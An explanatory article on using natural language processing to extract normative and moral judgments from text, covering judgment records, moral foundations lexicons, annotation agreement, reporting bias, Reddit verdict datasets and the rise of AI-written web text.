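# Extracting Normative Judgments from Large Text Corpora with Natural Language Processing

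## What a normative judgment in text consists of

Extracting normative judgments from text means finding passages in which somebody judges an action right or wrong, and turning each one into structured data that a researcher can count and compare. The sources are ordinary writing, such as newspapers, parliamentary minutes, advice columns and social media posts. The tools come from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that develops programs to analyse and produce human language. A careful reader could do this by hand for a few hundred pages, but NLP makes it feasible for millions of documents, though it introduces errors that someone then has to measure.

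The field is young and has grown quickly. *A Survey on Modelling Morality for Text Analysis* (Reinig, Becker and colleagues, 2024) covers 116 papers, of which three appeared in 2014 and 34 in 2023. Much of the demand comes from social science. Of the 65 papers that analysed texts to answer a research question, 46 came from the political and social sciences, 11 from media and communication studies and 5 from psychology. One project studied the moral messages in COVID-19 vaccine campaigns, and another used social media discussions to predict protests. Psychologists also use text to test theories of morality. AI developers are interested too. Thirty of the 116 papers concern morality in AI systems, often the moral biases that a language model has picked up from its training text, and some researchers propose using text to teach AI systems values.

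### Evaluative and deontic judgments

A normative judgment is a judgment that an action is right, wrong, good, bad, required, permitted or forbidden. Definitions in the literature are often looser. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey of 45 datasets by Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, counts any evaluation of a behaviour or situation that rests on norms or principles. Philosophers divide normative judgments into evaluative and deontic ones. Evaluative judgments, such as "That was cruel", place an action somewhere between good and bad. Deontic judgments, such as "You must not do that", concern what people are required, permitted or forbidden to do.

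The difference between evaluative and deontic judgments affects how labels should be designed. Berker (2022), in *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*, points out that goodness and badness come in degrees, while the basic deontic statuses do not. One act can be worse than another, but not "more forbidden". There is also a neutral point between good and bad but not between required and forbidden, since a merely permitted act does not lie halfway along a scale. Berker gives the example of a much-cited psychology experiment that asked people to rate actions from 1 to 7, with 1 marked "forbidden", 4 "permissible" and 7 "obligatory". It is hard to say what a 3 would mean. Scoring every judgment in a text between −1 and +1 creates the same problem for judgments that use "must".

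Deontic terms also convert into one another. If leaving is forbidden, then staying is required and leaving is not permitted. Evaluative terms do not convert this way, because it may be good to give a stranger a lift but not bad to drive past.

The evaluative family also has a far larger vocabulary than the deontic one, as Tappolet notes in *The normativity of evaluative concepts*, because it includes specific terms such as "generous", "fair" and "courageous". Many of these are what philosophers call thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. Calling someone courageous expresses approval, but also reports that the person can stand up to danger. "Cruel" works in the same way. The deontic family has only a handful of words, and those words have other uses. "You ought to use a smaller screwdriver" is advice about means to an end, and "there ought to be world peace" assigns no task to anybody.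 Evaluative judgments are therefore hard to find because their wording varies so much, and deontic ones because the same words are so often used for something else.

Rudolf Carnap rejected the division between evaluations and prescriptions, holding that "killing is bad" is only the command "don't kill" in a misleading grammatical form. An extraction project can keep the two separate without settling that dispute, because converting one into the other might add something the speaker never meant. For example, a diner who calls a small tip stingy has not claimed that anyone is obliged to leave a large one.

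### Frequency, sentiment, stance and judgment

Four properties of an action in text are easy to confuse: how common the action is, how pleasant the words about it are, whether a speaker supports it, and whether the speaker judges it right or wrong.

How often people do something is an unreliable measure of whether they approve of it. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) separated descriptive norms (what most people do) from injunctive norms (what most people approve or disapprove of). In one of their experiments, 139 hospital visitors returned to a parking garage and found a handbill under the windscreen wiper. When the experimenters had covered the floor with litter, 41% of drivers dropped the handbill, compared with 11% when they had cleaned it. Both groups came from a society that widely disapproved of littering, yet their behaviour varied with the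 evidence of what others had done. Cialdini and his colleagues also explain that people confuse the two kinds of norm because what a society approves of is often what its members do.

Sentiment is the positive or negative feeling that a text expresses, while stance is whether somebody is for or against a stated target. *Cross-Target Stance Detection* (2024) explains that sentiment can belong to a text as a whole, but stance always needs a target, and the two can point in opposite directions. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, describe a tweet that praises Jeb Bush as the only sane candidate in the Republican field. The tweet never mentions Donald Trump, but a reader can infer that its author is probably against him. The stance label also depends on how the researcher phrases the target, so a tweet in favour of "legalization of abortion" is against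 the "pro-life movement".

A person can support something without judging it morally right. Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, sort attitudes into preferences, conventions and moral convictions. Some people's views on abortion are preferences, based on wanting protection against an unwanted pregnancy. Others follow the conventions of their religious community, and others hold a moral conviction because they see abortion as a basic question of right and wrong. The word "wrong" does not always express a moral judgment. Americans who say that it is wrong to drive on the left are making a normative judgment but not a moral one, because they mean that it breaks a local rule and do not object to British drivers doing it.

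Skitka and colleagues can tell the kinds apart because they ask people directly how far an attitude reflects their core moral beliefs. Across 21 issues, the strength of moral conviction people reported correlated at 0.50 with how far they thought their view was objectively true, which suggests that the answers measure something real. A researcher who has only the text cannot ask and must rely on the wording, which often leaves the answer unclear.

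Here is an invented remark in which all four properties come apart:

"Hardly anyone scatters ashes on our beach. It's a lovely way to say goodbye, and there's nothing wrong with it. But I'm voting for the ban because the wind blows the ashes into my café."

The speaker judges the action permitted but opposes it. The action is also rare and described in warm words. A reader could wrongly infer a taboo from the rarity, praise from the warm words, or condemnation from the speaker's vote against it.

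### The judgment record

The structured result of extraction is a judgment record. It holds the action, the person or group who judges it (the holder), whether the holder is for or against, the reason or value given, and the context. Consider this sentence:

"The minister said the strikers were right to block the port, but most residents called it shameful."

It yields two records.

| Field | Record 1 | Record 2 |
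|---|---|---|
| Action | Strikers block the port | Strikers block the port |
| Holder | The minister | Most residents |
| For or against | For ("right") | Against ("shameful") |
| Reason or value given | None | None |
| Context | During a strike; the author reports the minister's words | During a strike; the author reports the residents' words |

The author has judged nothing, so there is no third record. Wiebe, Wilson and Cardie (2004), in *Annotating Expressions of Opinions and Emotions in Language*, developed a notation that shows this. Annotators applied it to 10,000 sentences from the world press, marking each opinion's source, attitude and, in some cases, target. Sources are nested. In "Sue thinks that the election was fair", readers know Sue's view only through the writer, so the source of the opinion is the chain ⟨writer, Sue⟩. The port sentence contains ⟨writer, minister⟩ and ⟨writer,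 most residents⟩. The writer alone is the source only of the report that the minister and the residents spoke as they did, which Wiebe and her co-authors class as an objective speech event. An author could have written the sentence whether they admired or loathed the blockade. If it read "the minister disgracefully defended the strikers", it would need a third record, with the author as holder and the minister's defence as the action.

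Even this short sentence requires some decisions. "It" most naturally refers to the blockade, but it could refer to the minister's remark, in which case the second record needs a different action. "Right to block" implies that the blockade was at least permitted, but leaves open whether the strikers had a duty to do it. "Shameful" is also hard to classify, because Berker places it in a third family, the fitting, which covers what merits a given response, such as shame or admiration. "Against" is a safe entry for it, while "forbidden" would go beyond what the residents said.

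The value field is the hardest to leave empty. The sentence states no value, though a coder can easily imagine that the minister cares about fairness to workers and the residents about loyalty to the town. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) annotates German passages in which a writer uses a moral value to back a demand. Its frame is close to the judgment record and covers the value, the demand and the people involved. In 47% of cases the demand was implicit. For example, when a writer remarked that women still earn less than men although the constitution promises equality, the annotators supplied the demand that employers should pay them equally. Such inferences can be reasonable, but a dataset should keep them separate from what the text states.

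Most projects record much less than this. Reinig and colleagues found that 77 papers assigned moral labels to whole documents, usually tweets or Reddit posts, and only nine encoded who held the moral view and what it was about. When a project doesn't record the holder, coders may label different people's values. One Reddit comment in the survey called the Dutch politician Geert Wilders "worryingly on the fascist side of things". One trained coder labelled it with authority, probably thinking of Wilders's own values, while two others chose equality, the value of the person criticising him. Omitting the target can be just as misleading. In American arguments about abortion, conservatives appeal to care and harm on behalf of the unborn, and liberals do so on behalf of women, so a "care" label alone makes the two sides look alike.

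Some projects deliberately count the views an author reports as the author's own. Mohammad and colleagues told their annotators to treat a tweet as support by the tweeter even if it only quotes or retweets somebody else's favourable stance. That may be a reasonable assumption for retweets, but applied to the port sentence, the rule would label the author as both for and against the blockade.

### Naming the value, and what papers mean by "moral"

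When a text does give a value, researchers usually label it with one of two schemes from psychology. Moral foundations theory holds that moral judgments come from several kinds of quick intuition, which are partly innate and then shaped by culture. The standard list has five foundations, each paired with its opposite: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity (also called purity) and degradation. If the residents had said that the strikers betrayed the town, the label would be loyalty, on its negative side. Of the 116 papers that Reinig and colleagues reviewed, 84 used this theory, but in several versions. Some merge each pair into one label, others keep ten separate labels, and others add liberty and oppression, so scores from different papers are often based on different sets of labels. Clausen and colleagues report two existing criticisms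 of the theory, that its choice of foundations is arbitrary and that it has a European and American slant.

The other scheme is Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which treats values as general guidelines that people rank by importance and use to motivate or judge actions. The original ten are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They fall into four larger groups (openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence), and a later version of the theory splits the ten values into 19. The scheme covers more than morality, since a person can prize achievement without thinking that unambitious people do anything wrong. *MoVa* (2025), which compares four such frameworks, draws on a dataset of 21,374 short scenarios, each labelled with one of the ten values.

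Both schemes classify what people care about without determining who is right. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023), a survey of 92 papers on morality in NLP, found that papers often blur the line between describing moral views and judging them. Sixty-one did not define the moral terms they used. Forty-nine relied on moral foundations theory and six on Schwartz's values. Twenty-six mentioned an ethical theory from philosophy, such as the view that consequences decide what is right, but only 16 of those discussed one in any detail. Seventeen drew on neither moral psychology nor moral philosophy.

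Where papers did define their terms, the definitions differed. "Morality" was a set of principles in one paper, a system of values in another, and socially constructed expectations or norms of behaviour in others. Several papers used it as a synonym for "moral value" or "moral foundation". One treated moral foundations theory as an ethical framework, which would turn a description of people's intuitions into a standard for judging them. Vida and colleagues connect this to the is-ought problem, which is that statements about what people do or think cannot by themselves establish what people ought to do. They list eleven papers that presented their work as descriptive or applied ethics and then built models that produce judgments about new situations.

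Things have improved only slightly since. Clausen and colleagues counted a dataset's theory as defined if the dataset's makers said anything beyond the theory's name. Of the 45 datasets, nine named a theory but said nothing more about it, and eight more named no theory.

### Three kinds of method, and how to score them

A lexicon is a list of words, each with a label or score. A program matches the list against a text and adds up the hits. This takes little computation, and anyone can inspect the list, but the method ignores context. On the port sentence, a lexicon might register one favourable and one unfavourable word without recording who used which. The problem is common. In the 11,503 passages that Becker and colleagues collected by searching for morality-related words, neutral uses, as in a report on research into child poverty, clearly outnumbered moralizing ones.

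To make a fine-tuned classifier, researchers take a language model that has already learned general patterns from a large body of text and train it further on labelled examples of one task. *MoralBERT* (2024) describes such a classifier for moral foundations, whose training data include 35,108 tweets that trained annotators labelled by hand. The classifier's output depends heavily on its labelled examples, including the mistakes in them.

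A prompted model is a large language model that is given plain-language instructions for the task, sometimes with a few worked examples, but no further training. The instructions replace the labelled data that would be used to train a classifier. Becker and colleagues tested several such models on their corpus and found that detailed instructions made more difference than added examples.

To score an extraction method, researchers compare its output with reference labels, the answers they count as correct, which usually come from human annotators. For example, 1,000 passages might contain 100 normative judgments according to the reference labels, while the method flags 120 passages.

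| | Reference: judgment | Reference: no judgment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method flags the passage | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Method does not flag it | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged passages that are correct, here 80/120, or 67%. Recall is the share of true cases that the method finds, here 80/100, or 80%. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.73 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a method cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

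The false negative rate is the share of true cases missed, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases wrongly flagged, here 40 of 900, or 4.4%. Because judgments are rare in this collection, even that low rate produces 40 false alarms against 80 correct finds, so a third of the flagged passages are wrong.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. If the same table describes two annotators, one flagging 120 of 1,000 passages and the other 100, they agree on 940 passages, or 0.94. If they flagged passages at random at those rates, they would both flag 1.2% of passages (0.12 × 0.10) and both leave 79.2% unflagged (0.88 × 0.90), for an expected agreement of 0.804. Kappa is (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), which here is 0.136/0.196, or 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement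 no better than chance.

Reference labels are only as reliable as the agreement between annotators, which kappa measures. On moral content that agreement is often poor. Annotators of one dataset used for *MoralBERT* reached a kappa of 0.32, and about half of the projects that Reinig and colleagues tabulated scored below 0.5 on kappa or a similar measure. The projects with high scores had all filtered their texts for moral language beforehand, which suggests that people disagree more about whether a passage is moral than about which value it involves. One team labelling news sentences got −0.03, slightly worse than chance, on whether a sentence was moral, but 0.85 on the type of value in the sentences they agreed were moral.

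Vague instructions probably account for part of this. About half of the annotation guidelines that Reinig and colleagues could obtain were a page or shorter. Becker and colleagues gave two annotators with a background in linguistics a checklist with positive and negative examples. The annotators' agreement on whether a passage moralizes was 0.71, although every passage they saw contained a word from the moral dictionary.

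## Choosing the texts, and what people leave unwritten

The choice of texts limits whose judgments an extraction project can find, because no later step can recover the opinion of somebody who wrote nothing. The main kinds of source differ in who writes them and in what those writers have reason to mention.

| Source | Whose judgments it holds | What it mostly lacks |
|---|---|---|
| News | Journalists, and the officials, experts and campaigners they quote | Ordinary conduct, and people whom reporters rarely interview |
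| Social media | Users who choose to post, above all the frequent posters | Silent readers, and opinions that users fear to post or moderators delete |
| Advice forums | People describing their own conflicts, and strangers who reply | Acts that seem too plainly right or wrong to ask about |
| Fiction | Characters and narrators, and the author only indirectly | Conduct too dull for a plot |
| Law | Legislators and judges | Conduct that is lawful but rude, unkind or admirable |
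| Historical text | People who could write and whose papers somebody kept | Most of the poor, and anyone who could not read or write |

Law and fiction need particular care in identifying whose judgment a text expresses. A statute records what a legislature required or forbade on a certain date, and it can stay in force long after most people have stopped agreeing with it. In a novel, a sentence praising treachery may express the view of a villain whom the author expects readers to despise. Historical texts are hard to compare across periods. If condemnation of duelling becomes more common between 1750 and 1850, opinion may have changed, or more kinds of people may have started to publish.

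### Why shared norms go unwritten

All of these sources suffer from reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen or are believed and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, demonstrated it with counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "hugged" 610,000. The phrase "was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time". In 2006, Americans had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often.

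The philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity partly explains this. It holds that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so people leave out what everyone already knows. They also prefer to write about what interests them, such as murder rather than breathing. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that the bias also varies by genre, since sports pages over-report sport, but they did not measure this.

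Their examples are facts and events, but the same reasoning applies to norms. People usually mention the norm against stealing a colleague's lunch only when somebody breaks it, so a corpus will contain many complaints about stolen lunches and few statements that people should leave other people's food alone. Norms that nearly everyone follows may hardly appear at all.

Reporting bias can also make a widely accepted act look controversial. Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 adults in a town approve of children playing in the public fountain and 50 disapprove. If 2% of those who approve and 40% of those who disapprove write one post each about it, there will be 19 favourable posts and 20 hostile ones. About 51% of the posts would then condemn an act that 95% of the adults accept.

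In general, if a share *d* of people disapprove of an act and they are *r* times as likely to write about it as everyone else, the share of written judgments that condemn it is *rd* / (*rd* + 1 − *d*). But *r* is usually unknown. When 51% of posts condemn the act, the share of people who disapprove could be 51% (if *r* is 1), 17% (if *r* is 5) or 5% (if *r* is 20), and we can't tell which from the posts alone. Trends can mislead for the same reason. If *r* rose from 20 to 40 in the town, perhaps because a local campaign had started, the share of posts condemning the act would rise to 68% without anyone changing their mind.

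Gordon and Van Durme offer some partial remedies, though these don't help with a norm that nobody alludes to. One is to look for sentences in which writers reveal what they take for granted. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" shows that dropped glasses usually break. By analogy, "he didn't even apologise" shows that the writer thinks he should have. Another is to count each distinct wording only once, since copied text such as song lyrics inflates the totals. For judgments, that would mean counting a syndicated column once.

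It is less clear how much this matters for language models, which learn mostly from text. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab et al., 2026) introduces SNIC (Situated Norms in Context), a test built around everyday physical norms. In a typical scene, somebody asks for "the mug" when both clean and dirty mugs are within reach. A person serving drinks presumably wants a clean one, while a person cleaning up wants a dirty one. The researchers showed 120 scenes to 210 people, kept the 51 in which the expected object received the most votes or tied for the most, and used rules to generate 9,000 variations of them.

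Abrams and colleagues tested 12 models. The best, GPT-4.1, chose the expected object 57% of the time from the description alone. When they added a formal version of the scene and a list of the norms, it scored 99.6%. The formal version made little difference by itself, so the list accounts for most of the gain. The researchers conclude that the models can follow such norms but do not know them well. They argue that the norms are hard to learn from text alone because people seldom spell out rules such as not using a stranger's toothbrush.

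That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because the researchers did not check how often the norms occur in training text. People also found the scenes ambiguous. Across all 51, participants picked only the expected object in half of their answers and picked it along with others in another third. A model that scored 57% may therefore have known the norm but been unsure whether it applied, and the list would have removed that doubt by showing what the test was about. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

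### Forums where readers give a verdict

Researchers who want explicit judgments of ordinary conduct often use r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum. A user describes a conflict and asks whether they were in the wrong, and other users reply with a standard code and usually a reason. These threads supply much of a judgment record directly, because the commenter is the holder, the code gives the verdict, and the post's title often names the action.

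The best-known dataset from the forum is Scruples, which Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) built from posts made between November 2018 and April 2019. It contains 32,766 anecdotes and 626,714 verdicts. The shares below are of individual votes in one portion of the data with 2,500 anecdotes.

| Code | Meaning on the forum | Label in Scruples | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTA | Not the asshole | The other person is wrong | 54.4% |
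| YTA | You're the asshole | The author is wrong | 29.8% |
| NAH | No assholes here | Nobody is wrong | 8.9% |
| ESH | Everyone sucks here | Everybody is wrong | 4.8% |
| INFO | More information needed | More information needed | 2.1% |

To turn comments into labels, Lourie and colleagues used only direct replies to the post, since replies to other comments are less independent. A program searched each reply for the codes and their spelled-out versions. If a comment contained two verdicts, the program kept the first, unless a word such as "but" or "however" between them signalled a change of mind. The verdict with the most votes became the anecdote's label. The researchers checked 625 comments by hand and found an average F1 of 0.92 for this step. Further rules turned 94% of the titles into short descriptions of an action, such as "not offering to pick up my friend".

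One conversion in the table may produce a stronger judgment than some voters meant. In an example from the dataset, a man tells a door-to-door salesperson that he isn't interested and shuts the door. All seven voters sided with the man, so the label records that the salesperson was in the wrong, even though the salesperson had only knocked. Some of the seven may have thought that nobody did anything wrong and typed the most familiar code.

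The votes were often divided. To measure how much this limits prediction, Lourie and colleagues imagined a predictor that is given the exact share of the community that would choose each verdict on each anecdote, and always picks the most popular one. They estimated that even this predictor would score only 0.71 on F1 averaged over the five labels. That score reflects small samples as well as real disagreement, because the median anecdote has just eight votes, and when opinion is closely split, so few voters can easily favor a different verdict from the wider community. Human predictors scored 0.49 and the best language model of the time 0.31. The researchers recommend predicting the full distribution of votes instead of the winner, which also preserves the minority's judgment.

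People disagreed less on simpler questions. Lourie and colleagues paired actions from the titles and asked crowd workers which was less ethical. For example, all five workers thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The best possible score on 10,000 such pairs rose to about 0.85, although some of the improvement comes from having two options instead of five.

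Later datasets from the forum are built differently. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) uses a collection with 15 million direct replies, and a program could extract verdicts from only about half of them, just over 7 million. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) covers 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and gives each one a consensus score, from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. It keeps only the YTA and NTA verdicts, which made up 98.6% of the total, compared with 84% in the Scruples figures.

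*A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) analysed a much larger set of 369,161 posts and 11 million comments. People labelled 5,090 posts with 29 types of dilemma, and a trained model labelled the rest. On average, 31% of verdicts went against the poster. Posters most often asked about obligations in relationships, but commenters were harshest on dishonesty. Verdicts were negative 45% of the time for cheating and 43% for deliberate misrepresentation, compared with 39% for intentional harm.

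Somebody who has badly injured another person is unlikely to ask a forum whether that was wrong, so the harms in the data are mostly mild. The data therefore do not show that people think lying is worse than hurting someone, as Yudkin and colleagues point out. They also surveyed 510 people, chosen to match the US census, about occasions when they had worried about being in the wrong. Across the 29 types, frequency on the forum correlated at 0.73 with frequency in the survey, and negative verdicts correlated at 0.68 with survey participants' ratings of wrongness. The forum is therefore a fair guide to which everyday dilemmas are common in the United States and which draw more blame. The correlations do not show that the forum and the survey participants assign the same level of blame, and the survey did not cover other countries.

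Scruples does not record who wrote the posts, but some users state their age and gender. *Moral judgments in online discourse are not biased by gender* (Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales, 2025) examines 33,421 posts from 2014 to 2020 that give both. Women wrote 65% of them, and nearly half of the writers were between 19 and 26. The odds of a negative verdict were 2.2 times as high for men as for women, but the difference was close to zero when the researchers compared posts that human raters agreed were similar. The overall gap probably arose because men posted about situations in which they were more often at fault. A researcher who saw only the overall totals could mistake this difference in what people post for prejudice among the voters.

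Less is known about the people who judge, although they hold the judgments being extracted. Reddit does not reveal who upvotes a comment. Yudkin and colleagues cite a figure that 44% of Reddit users are aged 18 to 29, but it covers the whole site. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) compares posters with their commenters and finds that verdicts also depend on the relationship between the two.

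### Topics, keywords and languages

Few projects can process a whole platform, so most collect posts about chosen topics or posts that contain chosen words. Either method affects the results. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (Cao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) contains 25,671 posts on seven topics from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. Three trained annotators labelled each post with a moral foundation or as non-moral. These are the results for five of the topics, with each foundation merged with its opposite.

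| Topic | Posts | Non-moral | Most common foundation among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou Asian Games | 3,656 | 18% | Care (29%) |
| Meeting of Chinese and US leaders | 1,420 | 40% | Fairness (49%) |
| Animal protection | 2,078 | 42% | Care (50%) |
| Volunteer army | 4,901 | 63% | Loyalty (43%) |
| People's livelihood | 6,130 | 70% | Care (43%) |

Care is the most common foundation in the corpus, but a different mix of topics would have changed that. Care accounts for half of the morally labeled posts on animal protection but only 3% of those on the leaders' meeting. A statement such as "Weibo users care most about harm" would therefore reflect the researchers' choice of topics as much as the users' concerns. Agreement between annotators also varied by topic, from a kappa of 0.92 on animal protection to 0.45 on people's livelihood.

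Keywords that imply a moral judgment can bias the sample toward texts that share it. A search for "animal cruelty" finds people who condemn what they describe, and misses a farmer who calls the same act "pest control". Searching for several neutral terms for the act reduces this bias. A random sample of the platform's posts avoids it, but most of those posts will contain no judgment of interest, which makes labelling expensive.

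An English corpus leaves out most of the world's writers. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that in August 2026, 36% of text pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, were only in English and 37% contained no English. Translating English posts into Chinese would not help, because the judgments would still come from English speakers.

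Researchers also cannot assume that a method built for English will work on Chinese text. Cao and colleagues argue that Chinese writers often express moral feeling indirectly, to save face and keep the peace, so a tool that looks for openly angry or approving words would miss much of it. Weibo's strict moderation also leads users to avoid heated remarks on sensitive subjects and hint instead, so a lack of complaints about a policy is poor evidence that people approve of it. The corpus gives researchers Chinese examples for training and testing their methods. It includes no matching English posts, so it cannot be used to measure how far Chinese and English differ, and it lacks whatever users decided not to post.

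### Text written by AI

A growing share of web text has had no human author since ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and estimate that in August 2026 about 24% contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. It was 33% on English-only pages and 17% on pages with no English. Among .com pages it was 30%, compared with about 6% on .gov and .edu pages.

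Other estimates vary, partly because they count different things. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found signs of AI authorship in 35% of English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, and in one in ten of all the pages it sampled in July 2026, regardless of age. The second figure is less than a third of Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English-only pages. Pew reported the share of pages its detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues adjusted for the detectors' errors and left out pages with very little text. The true figure is uncertain, but every estimate has risen steeply.

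The sources researchers use most for moral judgments seem less affected by AI writing, though the figures are older. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 that detected AI use in about 9%, mostly in small local papers. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate of 2.5% for Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024, a period that began before ChatGPT was released.

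A judgment record needs a holder, and a page that a language model wrote without human direction has none. The model may produce "it is wrong to read your partner's messages" because many people once wrote similar sentences, or because its developer trained it to give that kind of answer. Either way, the sentence does not record another person's opinion. One operator can publish thousands of such pages in a day, so the number of pages does not show how many people agree. Dolezal and colleagues (2026), quoted in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026), also found evidence that AI-generated text makes the web more positive in sentiment and less varied in meaning. A researcher could mistake that for growing approval and agreement among people.

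AI-edited text is harder to classify. Somebody who asks a chatbot to tidy up a complaint about a neighbour still holds the judgment in it, so deleting the post would lose a real opinion. Visokay and colleagues' estimates combine edited and fully generated pages, and therefore overstate how much text a researcher should discard.

The simplest safeguard against AI-written text is to use text from before November 2022, as Scruples does, but this rules out any study of current opinion. For newer text, researchers can run a detector. Pew ran two versions of the same company's detector on 62,370 pages and found that they agreed on 96%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.61, because most pages were plainly human and easy to agree on. Such detectors can estimate how much of a corpus is AI-written, but their errors matter more for single documents, and a researcher who uses one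 as a filter will delete some human judgments and keep some artificial ones.

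## Finding judgments through moral words and modal verbs

Most passages in a corpus contain no normative judgment, so the next step is to find the ones that do. The method that takes the least computation is to search for words that people use when they judge, including moral words, such as "cruel" and "unfair", and modal verbs, such as "must" and "may", which can express obligation or permission. A program can search millions of documents this way, but it will also find many passages in which the words mean something else.

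### How a moral lexicon scores a text

Three lexicons based on moral foundations theory are widely used. *Moral reckoning* (Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues, 2025) traces how these lexicons developed. Jesse Graham and colleagues published the first, the Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD), to compare sermons from liberal and conservative American churches.

| Lexicon | Entries | Where the words come from | What a match adds |
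|---|---|---|---|
| MFD (2009) | 295 words and word stems | Thesauruses and conversations among researchers | 1 to the word's foundation |
| MFD2.0 (2019) | 2,103 | An expanded list, with words of similar meaning added | 1 to the word's foundation |
| eMFD, the extended version (2021) | 3,270 | Passages that crowd workers highlighted in news articles | A weight from 0 to 1 for each of the five foundations |

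Hopp, Fisher and colleagues (2021) argued in *The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)* that word lists written by a few experts may not match most people's moral intuitions. They assigned each crowd worker one foundation per article and asked them to highlight the parts that reflected it. The lexicon draws on highlights by 510 people in 991 articles. A word's weight for a foundation is the number of times workers looking for that foundation highlighted the word, as a fraction of the times they saw it. If they saw "kill" 500 times while looking for care and harm, and highlighted it 400 times, its care weight is 0.8.

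*Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) lists "pocket", "income" and "drivers" among the words with the highest care weights, alongside "tortured" and "cruel". The first three probably appear because workers highlighted phrases, not single words.

For the two older lexicons, the usual score is the number of matches per 100 words:

score = 100 × (matches for the foundation) / (words in the text)

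Here is an invented passage of 25 words:

"It was cruel to break up the protest. The strikers wanted to protect their jobs, and they did not obstruct a single ship all week."

The MFD lists "cruel" and "protect" under care, and "protest" and "obstruct" under authority. With virtue and vice words merged, the passage scores 100 × 2/25 = 8 for both foundations. Some researchers divide by the number of moral words instead, which gives each foundation a share of 2/4, or 0.5. The choice can change the results, since adding 25 words about the weather would lower the scores per 100 words to 4 but leave the shares at 0.5. Rehbein and colleagues note that studies often give no reason for their choice of formula.

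With the eMFD, the program averages the weights of the matched words. If the four words had care weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 (invented figures), the passage would score 0.3 for care.

The MFD result is misleading here. The writer defends the protest, denies that the strikers obstructed anyone, and shows no sign of concern for obedience or order. The passage scores as high on authority as on care because the program counts words but ignores "not" and what the writer is arguing.

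### How well the scores match human readings

Graham and colleagues chose sermons because preachers talk openly about how to live, and the MFD gave the results they expected. Liberal preachers used more words for care and fairness, and conservative preachers used more for loyalty, authority and purity. Coders who read the passages without knowing their origin confirmed the pattern. But when the researchers counted words in speeches from American party conventions, they found no distinctive moral content.

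Rehbein and colleagues ran a stricter test on German party manifestos about immigration, culture and the media. Two trained coders marked every value, action or goal that a party presented as moral or immoral, and four coders assigned the foundations. Scores based on the two coders' markings correlated at 0.79 to 0.98. No lexicon's scores correlated significantly with the coders' on all four foundations that appeared in the texts. The MFD and MFD2.0 did not correlate significantly with each other on care or authority.

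The comparison may have missed some real correlations, because it used scores for each combination of party and topic, which left few data points, and the English lexicons were applied to translated text. But word counts may also have done badly because only about a fifth of the passages the coders marked named an abstract value such as freedom. The rest described actions and goals, mostly without strongly moral words. Hopp and colleagues also found limited agreement between lexicons in English. On 1,985 news articles, the eMFD's scores correlated with those of the matching MFD2.0 categories at between 0.16 and 0.62.

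A lexicon can match a moral word correctly but attribute the judgment to the wrong person or party. Rehbein and colleagues quote a conservative member of the German parliament who said that the Greens had called for "fair digital markets". A lexicon would count "fair" as evidence of the speaker's values, although the demand came from a rival party. Another problem is that liberal and conservative politicians attach different meanings to the same moral terms, as Kraft and Klemmensen found in *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric*.

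It is also unsafe to infer a person's values from how often they use moral words. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) describes an earlier study that compared people's Facebook posts with their answers to a moral questionnaire. The two were related for some moral foundations but not others, and the strength of the relationship varied. Better word lists may help somewhat. *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)* (2025), another lexicon built by crowd workers, outperformed earlier ones in most of its tests. But a longer or better-weighted list still does not show whose view the words express.

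### Telling obligation from inference

Deontic modality, the use of words such as "must", "may" and "should" to express obligation or permission, provides a second cue. It can catch judgments that contain no moral word, such as "he must apologise". But in "he must be home by now", the same verb expresses a conclusion drawn from evidence, which linguists call epistemic modality, rather than an obligation. The rest of the sentence usually shows which meaning is intended. Apologising is something he can choose to do, while "be home by now" describes a present state. "He must be home by ten" expresses an obligation.

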